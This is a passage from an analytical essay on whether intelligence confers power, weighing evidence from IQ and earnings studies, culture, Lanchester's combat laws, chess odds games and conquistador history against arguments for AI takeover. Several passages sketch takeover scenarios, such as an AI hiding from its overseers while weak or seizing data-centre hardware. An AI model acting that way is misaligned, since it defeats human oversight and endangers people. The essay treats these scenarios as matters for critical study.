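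So premise 2 does not always have a definite meaning. A virologist and a mayor can each do things the other cannot, and there may be no fact about which of them has more power. The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no power is greater. Tarsney notes that one agent can have such power without leaving others with less. If friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that the first to suggest a topping gets it, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's gain in power is at least partly a loss for others.

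### Leaders and high earners

Sweden has unusually good evidence on the intelligence of people in charge, because its army tested nearly every man at 18 or 19. The written test covered problem-solving, numbers, words, shapes and technical understanding. The army converted the results to a scale from 1 to 9, on which the middle fifth of men get a 5 and the top 4 percent get a 9. In *Who Becomes A Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues linked these scores to records of more than 200,000 candidates for national and municipal office. Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* takes the following averages from that work.

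| Occupation (men) | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Yearly earnings, thousand kronor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
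| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

If intelligence scores follow a bell curve, the average member of parliament scores higher than about three quarters of Swedish men, and the average doctor scores higher than nearly nine tenths. The heads of large firms score well below doctors but earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman conclude that societies and firms do not choose their leaders for being the cleverest people available. They expect very intelligent machines to be more useful as engineers than as chief executives.

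The same data are also good evidence for premise 2. Average scores rise at each step from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Elected politicians also outscore their own brothers, and this gap is 70 percent as large as the gap between politicians and men in general, so family background explains only a minority of their advantage. Dal Bó and colleagues found that councillors had higher scores than the people they represented in 96 percent of municipalities.

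Army psychologists also interviewed the men and rated their capacity for leadership, based on traits such as social maturity and emotional stability. Members of parliament averaged 6.8, compared with 5.3 for men in general. Economists and political scientists had among the lowest leadership ratings of the elite groups, despite their high test scores. The correlation between the two measures is only 0.34, even though the interviewers saw each man's test result beforehand. They interviewed only men who had scored at least 5. This suggests that reasoning ability is one of several traits that help people into office, and that a very high level of it does not make up for a lack of the others.

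The Swedish scores permit a rough estimate of the correlation between intelligence and power, which Patel leaves vague. If members of parliament were the most powerful one in 20,000 Swedes, they would be about four standard deviations above average in power. Their intelligence is 0.7 standard deviations above average, which would imply a correlation a little under 0.2. This estimate is crude, since some mayors and company heads have more power than a backbencher, but it is hard to get a correlation anywhere near 0.5 from these figures.

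Earnings are easier to measure than power. Strenze's *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (2007) pooled longitudinal studies, in which researchers test people's intelligence and record how they fare years later. On average, intelligence correlated about 0.55 with education, 0.45 with occupational status and 0.2 with income. Strenze calls intelligence a powerful predictor, but not an overwhelmingly better one than parents' social position or school grades. A Macmillan textbook reports that the economist Jay Zagorsky found a somewhat higher correlation with income, 0.30, among 7,403 Americans followed for 25 years. Even a correlation of that size leaves 91 percent of the variation in income unexplained by intelligence.

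The power argument concerns what happens as intelligence keeps rising, and averages over a whole population are a poor guide to the top. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compares army test scores with later wages for 59,000 Swedish men. Average ability rose clearly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them in income. The pattern for occupational prestige was similar but less pronounced. Linköping University (2023) summarized the result as showing that people with extraordinary wages are no more deserving, in terms of cognitive ability, than those who earn half as much. The University of Amsterdam (2023) pointed to luck and social background as likely reasons, and noted that the data cover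 only Swedish men and only cognitive skills.

The plateau may be peculiar to Sweden. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts, using test scores for about 347,000 men born between 1962 and 1974 and their earnings at ages 35 to 45. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish and Swedish curves look almost the same. Within the top tenth, the Finnish curve gets steeper. Men in the top 1 percent of earners had an average test score at the 80th percentile, 12 percentiles above the average for men at the 90th percentile of earnings.

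Terviö calls the difference a mystery. He suggests that the two countries may separate wages from capital income differently, which would mostly affect the rich, or that some future high earners in Sweden did not try very hard on the test. His paper is a preliminary draft, and Statistics Finland had replaced the highest wages in his data with a single typical value, though he thinks this would, if anything, make the curve look flatter than it is. Because two similar countries give opposite answers, a ceiling at one standard deviation is not well established. But the Finnish result gives little support to the idea that the richest people are the cleverest, because a fifth of Finnish men outscored the average member of the top 1 percent.

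### Nations

Patel argues that intelligence brings power to societies more than to intelligent individuals. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died poor. Britain had many inventors like him and acquired an empire partly because of them. Patel takes the general idea from the economist Garett Jones, who claims in *Hive Mind* (2015) that a nation's average IQ matters far more than one's own. IQ tests are scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Jones estimates that one extra point goes with about 1 percent more pay for an individual but about 6 percent more income per head for a country.

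Jones explains the gap by spillovers, benefits that go to other people. People with higher scores tend to save more, which gives everybody more capital, and they cooperate more in repeated games. They may also vote for better policies. Where one mistake can ruin a product, a careful worker is also worth more when the other workers are careful. If Jones is right, studies of individuals miss most of the effect of intelligence, because the benefits show up in other people's incomes.

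Patel states the claim as a comparison of correlations, which he calls modest for individuals and strong for nations. That comparison cannot establish spillovers. If each IQ point added 1 percent to a person's income and the rest was luck, the correlation among individuals would be low. But luck would mostly cancel out over millions of people, so the correlation among countries could be close to 1 even though nobody's intelligence helped anybody else. Jones's comparison of 1 percent with 6 percent avoids this problem, because averaging removes luck without increasing the effect of each point, but it requires reliable figures for national IQ.

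Those figures are unreliable. Many come from collections by the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, who often relied on small or unrepresentative samples and filled gaps with estimates from neighbouring countries. Jelte Wicherts and two colleagues reviewed the African studies in 2010 and found an average of about 80, whereas Lynn had reported less than 70. The demographer Rebecca Sear concluded in 2022 that the national collections do not allow any valid comparisons. Jones can, however, point to international school tests in mathematics and science, which have better samples and also correlate with national income.

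Better samples don't show whether IQ raises income or income raises IQ. Richer countries have better schools and nutrition and less childhood disease, all of which raise test scores. Scores in many countries rose by around three points a decade during the twentieth century as living standards improved. Some of the 6 percent must be the effect of income on IQ, and nobody knows how much. If spillovers do account for a good part of it, a single brilliant machine would gain little. But a reader who replied to Patel imagined thousands of nearly identical copies working towards the same ends. Those copies might then get the benefits of a clever society without having to persuade one another to cooperate.

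### What a narrow range can hide

Apart from the national averages, these figures compare adults with each other. Defenders of premise 2 can object that people differ rather little in intelligence compared with the whole range from insects to possible machines, and that a strong relationship looks weak when the data cover only a small part of that range, a problem statisticians call range restriction.

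Suppose intelligence and power correlate 0.9 across a very wide range of minds, and both are scaled to have a variance of 1. Intelligence then accounts for 0.81 (0.9 squared) of the variance in power, and luck and everything else account for the other 0.19. In a group with a tenth of the spread in intelligence, the variance in intelligence is a hundredth as large, so intelligence contributes only 0.0081 to the variance in power, while luck and everything else still contribute 0.19. Intelligence therefore accounts for about 4 percent of the new total, 0.1981, and the correlation falls to the square root of that share, about 0.2. In general, if r is the correlation over the wide range and u is the fraction of the spread that remains, the correlation in the narrow group is ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²).

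That is about the size of Strenze's correlation with income, and close to the rough estimate for Swedish politicians. The range of intelligence can narrow further among successful people. In Terviö's data, the test scores of the middle half of men span about 1.5 standard deviations in the lower part of the earnings distribution, but only 0.9 at the top. Comparing presidents with each other would therefore be a poor way to find out whether a president needs intelligence.

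So weak correlations among people are compatible with a strong correlation over a wider range, but equally compatible with the absence of one. To get from 0.2 back to 0.9, one has to assume that each extra unit of intelligence keeps bringing as much power as it does among humans, and that luck matters no more for the new minds than for humans. Neither assumption follows from the arithmetic. Similarly, small differences in vision have little to do with pay among office workers. A study that included people with no sight at all would find a larger effect, but that effect would come entirely from the lower end of the range, so it would not show that exceptionally sharp eyesight would make an accountant rich.

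### Humans and other animals

Yudkowsky thinks the relevant difference in intelligence is the one between species. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he complains that the word "intelligence" makes people think of a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire with an IQ of 120. Social skill and enthusiasm help the billionaire, but those are also products of the brain, and no chimpanzee has enough of them to run a company. On his scale, the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is tiny compared with the distance from an amoeba to a human. To people who say that intelligence is no match for guns or money, he replies that guns had to be invented and that using money takes intelligence that mice lack. Humans started with weaker teeth and claws than their rivals and invented other ways to win.

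This avoids both halves of Patel's dilemma. Intelligence here means whatever mental abilities humans have and other animals lack. That is much broader than what IQ tests measure, but someone could still have it without having power. Humans also have vastly more power than other animals, and chimpanzees now survive mostly where humans leave them room.

The timing of humans' rise to power fits this argument poorly. People with brains much like ours have existed for about 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time they lived in small bands of hunter-gatherers. Farming is about 12,000 years old. The writer David Chapman says in *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He says their technology began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, through cultural evolution and without any increase in innate intelligence. The philosopher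 Magnus Vinding argues in *Reflections on Intelligence* that human power comes from a combination of things, including hands, language, tools and cooperation, and that a brain would achieve little without the rest.

Barak and Edelman argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more of other people's work, and that there is no reason to think he was cleverer. They estimate that the scientific revolution has led to a 10,000-fold increase in economic output, although people have the same brains they had as hunter-gatherers, or perhaps slightly smaller ones.

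Chapman overstates the case about the early period. Long before farming, humans controlled fire, crossed open sea to Australia and probably helped to kill off many of the largest animals there and in the Americas. No other ape has spread across the world. But the later growth in human power is still a serious problem for a simple version of Yudkowsky's argument, because if brains stayed the same while power increased thousands of times over, something other than individual intelligence caused most of the increase.

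### Accumulated culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), tries to show how little people can do with intelligence alone. One of his cases is John Franklin's Arctic expedition, which left England in 1845. Ice trapped both ships near King William Island, and the 105 surviving men abandoned them in 1848. All of the men died. The Netsilik Inuit, who had lived in the area for generations, knew how to find seals under the ice, make harpoons out of bone and antler, and build houses from snow. A British naval officer could have understood all of this, but nobody could have worked it all out in a few winters.

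Henrich also describes the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people showed them how to eat nardoo, a fern containing a substance that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha prepared it in a way that made it safe, though they probably did not know the chemical reason for each step. Burke and Wills left out some of the steps, grew weaker despite eating plenty of nardoo, and died. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a rescue party came.

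These cases are good evidence that culture matters, because the explorers and the local people had roughly the same natural abilities and very different results. They cannot show that intelligence doesn't matter, because none of them involved a being much more intelligent than humans. A mind that could deduce the chemistry of nardoo from a few days of feeling ill might have saved Burke and Wills, though it would have needed to know a great deal of chemistry already. Franklin's men were also handicapped by arriving in large numbers on King William Island, which could feed only small groups.

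In an experiment published in 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests involved physical tasks, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, telling which of two amounts was larger or choosing a tool to reach food. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 percent of these right, and the orangutans 59 percent. The other tests involved social tasks, such as copying someone's way of opening a tube, following a pointing hand or working out what a person was trying to do. The children got about 74 percent of these right, and the apes between 33 and 36 percent.

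Herrmann and her colleagues took this to mean that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, and that the rest of human superiority comes later, from what children learn with those skills. One weakness of the comparison is that a human ran all the social tests, so only the children were watching their own species. A two-year-old's brain is also far from fully developed. Adults are much better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning, but by then they have also had decades to learn from other people, and no experiment can raise children without that knowledge to separate its effect from that of brain development.

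Yudkowsky's side can reasonably reply that the capacity for culture is itself cognitive. Scientists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, surrounded by language and tools, and none learned to read a book or plant a field. If a mind must be able to copy exactly, follow an explanation and guess what a teacher means before it can use what others know, then culture is one of the ways intelligence brings power. The history of the last 12,000 years would then show how long intelligence took to have its full effect through culture, and would not be evidence for a rival cause.

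I find no way around this for the claim that intelligence is irrelevant to power.

The rejoinder gives less support to the claim that still more intelligence would bring still more power, because the capacity for culture may be a threshold. Barak and Edelman compare it to a threshold in computing. Very simple machines can run only some programs, but a machine above a certain level of complexity can run any program, given enough time and memory. Beyond that level, the limit is the resources of the whole system rather than the sophistication of each part. They think humans passed a similar point with language, after which people could combine their efforts without limit and individual intelligence stopped being the bottleneck. An AI takeover would require a second jump of the same kind, and they see no good evidence that there is one.

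The comparison with computers is only an analogy, and it allows for large differences in speed. Of two machines that can run the same program, one may finish in a second and the other in a century. If learning from others is what made humans powerful, a machine that could absorb most of what people have written, and pass on anything new to its copies at once, might accumulate knowledge much faster than any human society has. It would then gain power the same way humans did, without having to be a different kind of mind. But some of what societies have learned is not written down. The Netsilik learned to hunt seals by going out on the ice with people who already knew how, and Burke and Wills had watched the Yandruwandha prepare nardoo but still prepared it incorrectly.

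## Numbers, force and cooperation against intelligence

An open fight is the simplest test of premise 3, that intelligence brings power against large human systems as well as against individuals. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* that people are roughly equal by nature, because even the weakest man can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. For example, three frightened neighbours can attack a strong man at night while he sleeps.

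Hobbes thought people were even closer in mind than in body. He argued that prudence is only experience, which everyone gains at the same rate. He added, half-jokingly, that nearly everybody is content with his own share of wisdom, which is a good sign of an equal distribution. A superintelligence would by definition end that equality, and it would presumably be better at secret plots than its enemies. But Hobbes's point that the weak can join together against the strong does not depend on equal minds. It requires that the strong party can be hurt, that enough people see the danger, and that they manage to act together. A program running on computers in five countries might not meet even the first condition, because it has no single body to attack.

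Hobbes was pessimistic about whether people would act together. He writes in a later chapter that even a very large group cannot defend itself if each member follows their own judgement, because people who disagree about how to use their strength get in each other's way. A very few who agree can then subdue them easily. His remedy is a state with enough force to make everyone obey. He also explains that somebody might prevent cooperation through speech, because people, unlike bees, can use words to make good look evil and evil look good.

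In *Of the First Principles of Government*, David Hume asks why the few govern the many so easily. Force is always on the side of the governed, he says, so rulers have only opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to persuade the mamluks, the soldiers who did the driving. Rulers cannot rely on fear alone, Hume argues, because one man can physically overpower only a few others.

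This limits what any mind can do alone, but the limit is weaker than it looks. Hume adds that a tyrant's power may rest on the "presumed opinion of others". A guard who hates the tyrant may still obey because he expects the other guards to obey, and they may all be obeying for the same reason. Someone who controlled what the guards heard about each other could stay in power with hardly any real supporters. Intelligence would help with controlling that information, and an AI that could do the guards' work itself would not depend on their opinion.

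There is good evidence that ordinary people sometimes combine against the strong. Nomadic foragers usually have no chiefs who give orders, and the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, argues that this is deliberate. In his account, the followers dominate their leaders. They meet bossiness with disapproval, ridicule or disobedience, and in extreme cases they leave or kill the offender. Richard Lee, who lived with the !Kung of the Kalahari, recorded that one community ambushed a man called /Twi in daylight after he had killed several people. All the men shot him with poisoned arrows. A review in American Scientist of Boehm's later book *Hierarchy in the Forest* stresses how much vigilance it takes to keep the strong in check, even in societies that seem peaceful.

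But a foraging band has only a few dozen members. They all know one another, most of the men own lethal weapons, and a would-be chief can hardly plot without somebody noticing. Boehm also accepts that most settled farming societies were despotic, as ape societies are. As groups grew from dozens to many thousands, ordinary members outnumbered their leaders by more but lost control of them. His evidence therefore supports the limits argument best in small groups, while premise 3 is about large ones.

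### What numbers are worth in battle

In 1914 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out what a numerical advantage is worth when both sides have guns. Suppose A and B are the numbers of fighters still standing on each side. Each fighter on side A puts enemies out of action at a rate a, and each fighter on side B does so at a rate b. Losses then follow two equations:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

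Multiplying the first equation by aA and the second by bB makes both right-hand sides −abAB. So aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle, and the side with the larger term wins. Fighting strength is therefore individual effectiveness times the square of numbers. If 1,000 soldiers fight 600 who are equally good, the larger side destroys the smaller and has 800 left, because 1,000² − 600² = 800². Numbers are squared because a larger side fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more people.

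A side outnumbered ten to one therefore needs fighters a hundred times as effective to draw. If intelligence makes each fighter ten times as effective, that side still loses badly.

The law assumes that everyone can see and hit everyone else, that shooters switch to a new target as soon as one falls, and that nobody retreats, surrenders or sends for help. In a narrow mountain pass where men fight hand to hand, those at the back cannot join in, so the battle is a series of duels. Lanchester's other law, the linear law, describes this case. Strength is then effectiveness times numbers, so a side that is ten times as effective can draw when outnumbered ten to one. The linear law also applies when both sides fire blindly into an area where the enemy is hiding, because a smaller force then offers fewer targets. Real battles don't follow either law closely. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes fitted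 the equations to daily losses at Kursk and in the Ardennes in the Second World War, and reported in 2004 that none of the basic versions fitted well.

A good commander can also partly choose which conditions apply. Suppose 100 fighters face 1,000, but manage to meet them in ten separate groups of 100, one after another. The ten groups have a combined strength of 10 × 100², or 100,000, whereas the united army would have 1,000², or a million. Even under the square law, planning alone has reduced the effectiveness the small side needs from a hundred times the enemy's to ten times. This is roughly what Hobbes feared for a multitude that cannot agree.

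Inventing new weapons can also overcome a disadvantage in numbers, and has helped some armies fight more than a hundred times as effectively as their enemies. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, about 25,000 troops under British command, with machine guns, artillery and gunboats, fought about 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state. The British-led army killed around 12,000 of them and lost fewer than 50 of its own. Under the square law, killing about 250 enemies for each soldier lost, with half as many troops, means that each of its soldiers was about 500 times as effective as a Mahdist soldier. The Mahdists also attacked across open ground, which suited the machine guns. It took intelligence to invent these weapons, but they were made by an industrial economy with millions of workers, so the smaller army relied on many more people than the troops who fought.

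Defenders of the power argument can object that machines need not be outnumbered, because software can be copied. Under the square law, having ten times as many copies raises fighting strength as much as a hundredfold increase in skill. But each copy needs a computer and electricity, and to fight it also needs a weapon of its own or a way to take control of someone else's. The number of machines therefore depends on how much hardware they can get. A clever system might get a lot of it by earning money or breaking into data centres long before anyone thought of it as an enemy.

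### Chess with missing pieces

Lanchester's laws can be used to calculate how effective a small side needs to be, but not how much effectiveness intelligence provides. Chess offers a way to measure something similar, because a strong player can give "odds" by starting without some pieces. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* (The Intrinsic Perspective), imagines a machine a hundred times smarter than any human at everything. He says even he could easily beat it at chess if it started with only its king and pawns. He thinks a 30-second delay for the machine would let great human players win consistently at the computer strategy game Starcraft. He compares a lone machine's attempt to conquer the world to a Starcraft game in which it starts with one drone while its opponents' bases cover the entire map.

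Hoel is surely right about the king and pawns. The cases in between are more informative, and chess players have tried many of them. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing against the chess engine Stockfish when it starts without various pieces. On the Elo scale of chess skill, a player with a 400-point lead scores about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Titotal is rated about 1100, the best humans are a little above 2800, and titotal puts Stockfish at about 3550. With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten by avoiding wild tactics and trading pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points and a rook five, titotal began with 39 points against 30. After both sides had lost all their bishops and knights, the count was 27 against 18, so every even trade increased titotal's relative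 advantage.

When Stockfish played without one of its rooks, the same player lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one, and needed about 30 more to win one. The player's extra rook stays in the corner for most of the opening, and by the time it could come into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the material.

Stockfish had no special preparation for these games. Versions of Leela Chess Zero, a neural network program, that were trained for them do much better. According to *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024), the programmers trained Leela on games that it began without a knight, against a program that imitates strong human players. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares its style to rock-paper-scissors, where random play can't be exploited but a player who knows the opponent's habits can do better. When Leela is far behind, it picks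 moves that a perfect opponent would punish but that people tend to answer wrongly.

Grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs these programs on computers in his home and reports many of the results. His *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) covers the matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players in the world. He gave figures for other leading grandmasters in April 2025, in a reply to M ANSARI in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers a prize event at slow speed, where the players met in one place to prevent cheating. The times in the table are for each player, and the seconds are added after every move.

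| Missing piece | Human opponents | Time | Leela wins | Draws | Human wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Top-50 grandmasters, about 180 games | mostly 3 min + 2 s | about 85% | about 15% | none |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 min + 10 s | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster (older version) | 60 min + 30 s | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 7 | 5 | 2 |
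| Rook | Top-50 grandmasters | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 39 | 11 | 9 |
| Rook | Jerusalem players, average Elo 2166 | 90 min + 30 s | 18 | 8 | 5 |

Nakamura lost a blitz match at knight odds too, by 14 to 2. At queen odds he drew a match of "bullet" games, which are faster than blitz. In another challenge, Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that strong players, including several grandmasters, tried to finish ahead over 30 games. Only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 to 14, though he had a losing record on his first day.

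Leela does lose at bigger handicaps. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, beat it within about nine attempts when it began without bishops or knights. The post also warns that casual online results probably overstate the program's strength, because people who keep winning tend to move on to something harder, while people who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. Many also copy Leela's fast pace, although they have time to think. The Jerusalem event is better evidence because the humans played for money and used their time.

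In these results, how much material a program can give up and still match a human depends on the time control and apparently on the program's training. Kaufman estimates that in slow games Leela is an even match for a player rated about 2400 when it starts without a rook, and for one rated about 2600 when it starts without a knight. At blitz speed, the rook-odds version performed at 2909, nearly 600 points better than in Jerusalem, so the human's thinking time mattered more than the difference between a knight and a rook. Titotal, rated 1100, easily beat Stockfish at queen odds, but the Leela Chess Zero project says that a human needs to be close to international master level to break even in blitz against the Leela version that gives up a queen. Both programs are far stronger than any human at ordinary chess. Some of the gap may come from the clock, but a program trained to expect human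 mistakes seems to use its remaining pieces much better.

Chess could make intelligence look less useful than it is in the world. A chess player can't recruit a new piece, bribe an enemy bishop, invent a weapon or move in secret. Titotal acknowledges most of this and adds that human generals have won while heavily outnumbered. A chess player also can't postpone the game. One of titotal's readers objected that a hostile AI would not reveal itself while it was weak, so humans might not know there was a fight until they had lost it. Avoiding the fight is probably the best option for a weak but clever party, but an AI would have to stay hidden from the people who inspect and retrain it, and perhaps from other AI systems, while it got stronger.

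A machine also doesn't have to be better at everything to beat humans. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* points out that Stockfish beats humans even though they understand some positions better than it does.

In other ways chess overstates the advantage of intelligence. A chess program sees the entire board, knows the rules exactly and can work out what would follow from each move. Leela's odds versions had also played more than a million games against people by December 2025, and could lose without consequence. A machine in conflict with a government might get one attempt, against an opponent it could only roughly simulate. The human chess player also has to play alone and by the rules, whereas a government could consult its allies or cut the power. The handicaps in chess are also much smaller. A side missing a rook still has 34 points of material against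 39, while a newly built AI system would own close to nothing and the world's governments have armies. Titotal remarks that intelligence would not easily protect an AI from a missile heading for its server farm at 800 kilometres an hour.

### Small forces and large empires

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks history shows that such enormous handicaps are not always decisive. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts), he describes three small European forces that took over large parts of the world in the early sixteenth century. He argues that someone who wants to take over the world doesn't first need more power than everyone else combined.

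Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 of them lived in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés talked his way into the city, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own arrived to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs then drove him out of the city with heavy losses, but he came back in 1521 and captured it.

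Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He also seized the emperor, by ambushing his retinue at a meeting Pizarro had promised would be peaceful. Afonso de Albuquerque captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and sometimes from enemies who had more cannons. Kokotajlo says Afonso had completed his plan by 1513. This slightly overstates Afonso's success, because his attack on Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, failed that year.

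Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains only part of this success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them. He attributes the rest to strategic and diplomatic cunning, which he thinks came mostly from experience. The Portuguese had been capturing ports and building forts along the African coast for a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might need only a similar advantage over its opponents, not miraculous technology.

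By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés began the final assault on Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many from peoples who hated Aztec rule. The defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. About one attacker in a hundred was Spanish, and the two armies may well have been the same size. Cortés's victory is therefore consistent with Lanchester's arithmetic, because he had recruited the numbers he needed. The Spanish later betrayed these allies.

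The strongest reply to anyone who relies on human numbers is that numbers are an obstacle only while people stay on the same side. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict between humans and other humans with AI advisers, in which the advisers' side wins and the advisers become the real rulers. But Cortés could recruit local allies because there was already a large population of discontented subjects who could fight. The Tlaxcalans, his most important allies, were also using him against their own enemies. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that the Spanish wrote extensively about their own exploits and presented the conquest as a just war. Some of Cortés's reputation for cunning comes from letters to his king in which he was justifying an illegal expedition.

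Matthew Barnett replied to Kokotajlo that the Spanish conquests in the Americas succeeded mainly because of Old World diseases. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did and killed the emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Barnett adds that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas.

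Kokotajlo first accepted part of this and limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the limit after reading three large books on the subject, and in the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* he says his overall opinion has not changed. His best evidence against Barnett is Afonso, who won without the help of an epidemic. But Afonso wanted ports and did not try to rule the empires behind them, so his example supports a smaller claim. The order of events in Mexico also favours Barnett to some extent. Cortés entered the city and captured the emperor before smallpox arrived, but he then lost the city, and the epidemic came before his second, successful attack. The disease also killed many of his allies.

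The conquistadors had quite a few failures, although Kokotajlo says they did not have many and denies that he picked unusual successes. In 1517, two years before Cortés arrived, Maya warriors drove off an expedition led by Francisco Hernández de Córdoba, who died of his wounds. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander Cortés had defeated in Mexico, marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four people from his expedition lived to reach Mexico. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697, and Spain never conquered the Mapuche in southern Chile. The peoples who resisted longest mostly had no single ruler whose capture would paralyse everyone else. Centralised empires were much larger and richer, but a small force could take them over more quickly because so many people already obeyed one man.

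Even on Kokotajlo's reading, nobody in these cases was much more intelligent than anybody else. The cases show that a few people can sometimes take control of millions, which counts against Hoel's claim that a small force always faces a no-win scenario. They do not show that greater intelligence would make this happen reliably. Kokotajlo says that if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion is even stronger, because an AI would not need one either. That makes takeover by a small force more plausible, but it would also mean that the conquistadors won through weapons, disease, timing and luck, and an AI would need those.

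### The emus

One of Ceglowski's examples against the power argument involves a much larger gap in intelligence, between humans and emus. In the early 1930s, as he tells it, Australia sent motorised troops with machine guns against emus that were damaging farmers' crops. The birds scattered, avoided pitched battles and won.

The real campaign was smaller than his joke suggests. In November 1932 Major G. P. W. Meredith went to the Campion district of Western Australia with two soldiers, two Lewis guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition. There were perhaps 20,000 emus. The birds split into small groups and ran when the shooting started, and a truck carrying one of the guns could not keep up with them. Meredith withdrew after a few days, then tried again. By the end he claimed 986 kills, at almost exactly ten rounds each.

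The assumptions behind Lanchester's square law did not hold. The soldiers couldn't keep many targets in view, so their machine guns were worth little more than rifles. Human intelligence had produced the guns and the truck, but it did not enable three men to cover several places at once. A machine might have similar trouble with a scattered population, which would be harder to paralyse than an empire with one ruler.

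The emus did not threaten the soldiers, however, and Australia had made little effort to kill the birds. The government went back to paying bounties for dead emus, which got a large number of people to hunt them. In six months of 1934, hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties.

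## Whether institutions are intelligent

The Australian bounty on emus worked without a commander to plan where hunters would go. Each hunter only had to know that the government paid for dead birds. The hunters were intelligent, but it is less clear that the bounty system coordinating them was.

One version of the limits argument holds that institutions are unintelligent systems with intelligent parts. If so, the enormous power of states and markets does not come from intelligence, and a more intelligent machine would not automatically have an advantage over them. Other writers argue that institutions are already more intelligent than any person, so people have lived with superintelligence for centuries and have nothing to fear from it. Both groups offer reassurance, but they can both be right only if they mean different things by "intelligent".

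### Intelligent parts and unintelligent wholes

A whole can lack the properties of its parts. An orchestra of excellent players will sound terrible if they play different pieces. Likewise, a group can make unsound judgments even when every member reasons correctly.

Suppose three judges must decide whether a man owes damages for breach of contract. By law, he owes damages if and only if the contract was valid (P) and he broke it (Q).

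| | P: the contract was valid | Q: he broke it | P and Q: he owes damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's views are consistent, but different majorities of the court hold that the contract was valid, that the man broke it, and that he does not owe damages. The court's conclusions therefore contradict one another, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma.

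Changing the voting rule doesn't help much. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) describe the dilemma as one illustration of a general impossibility theorem they had proved two years earlier. The theorem covers procedures that accept any consistent opinions the members might hold, give every member equal weight, and settle each proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition. No procedure of this kind always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgments.

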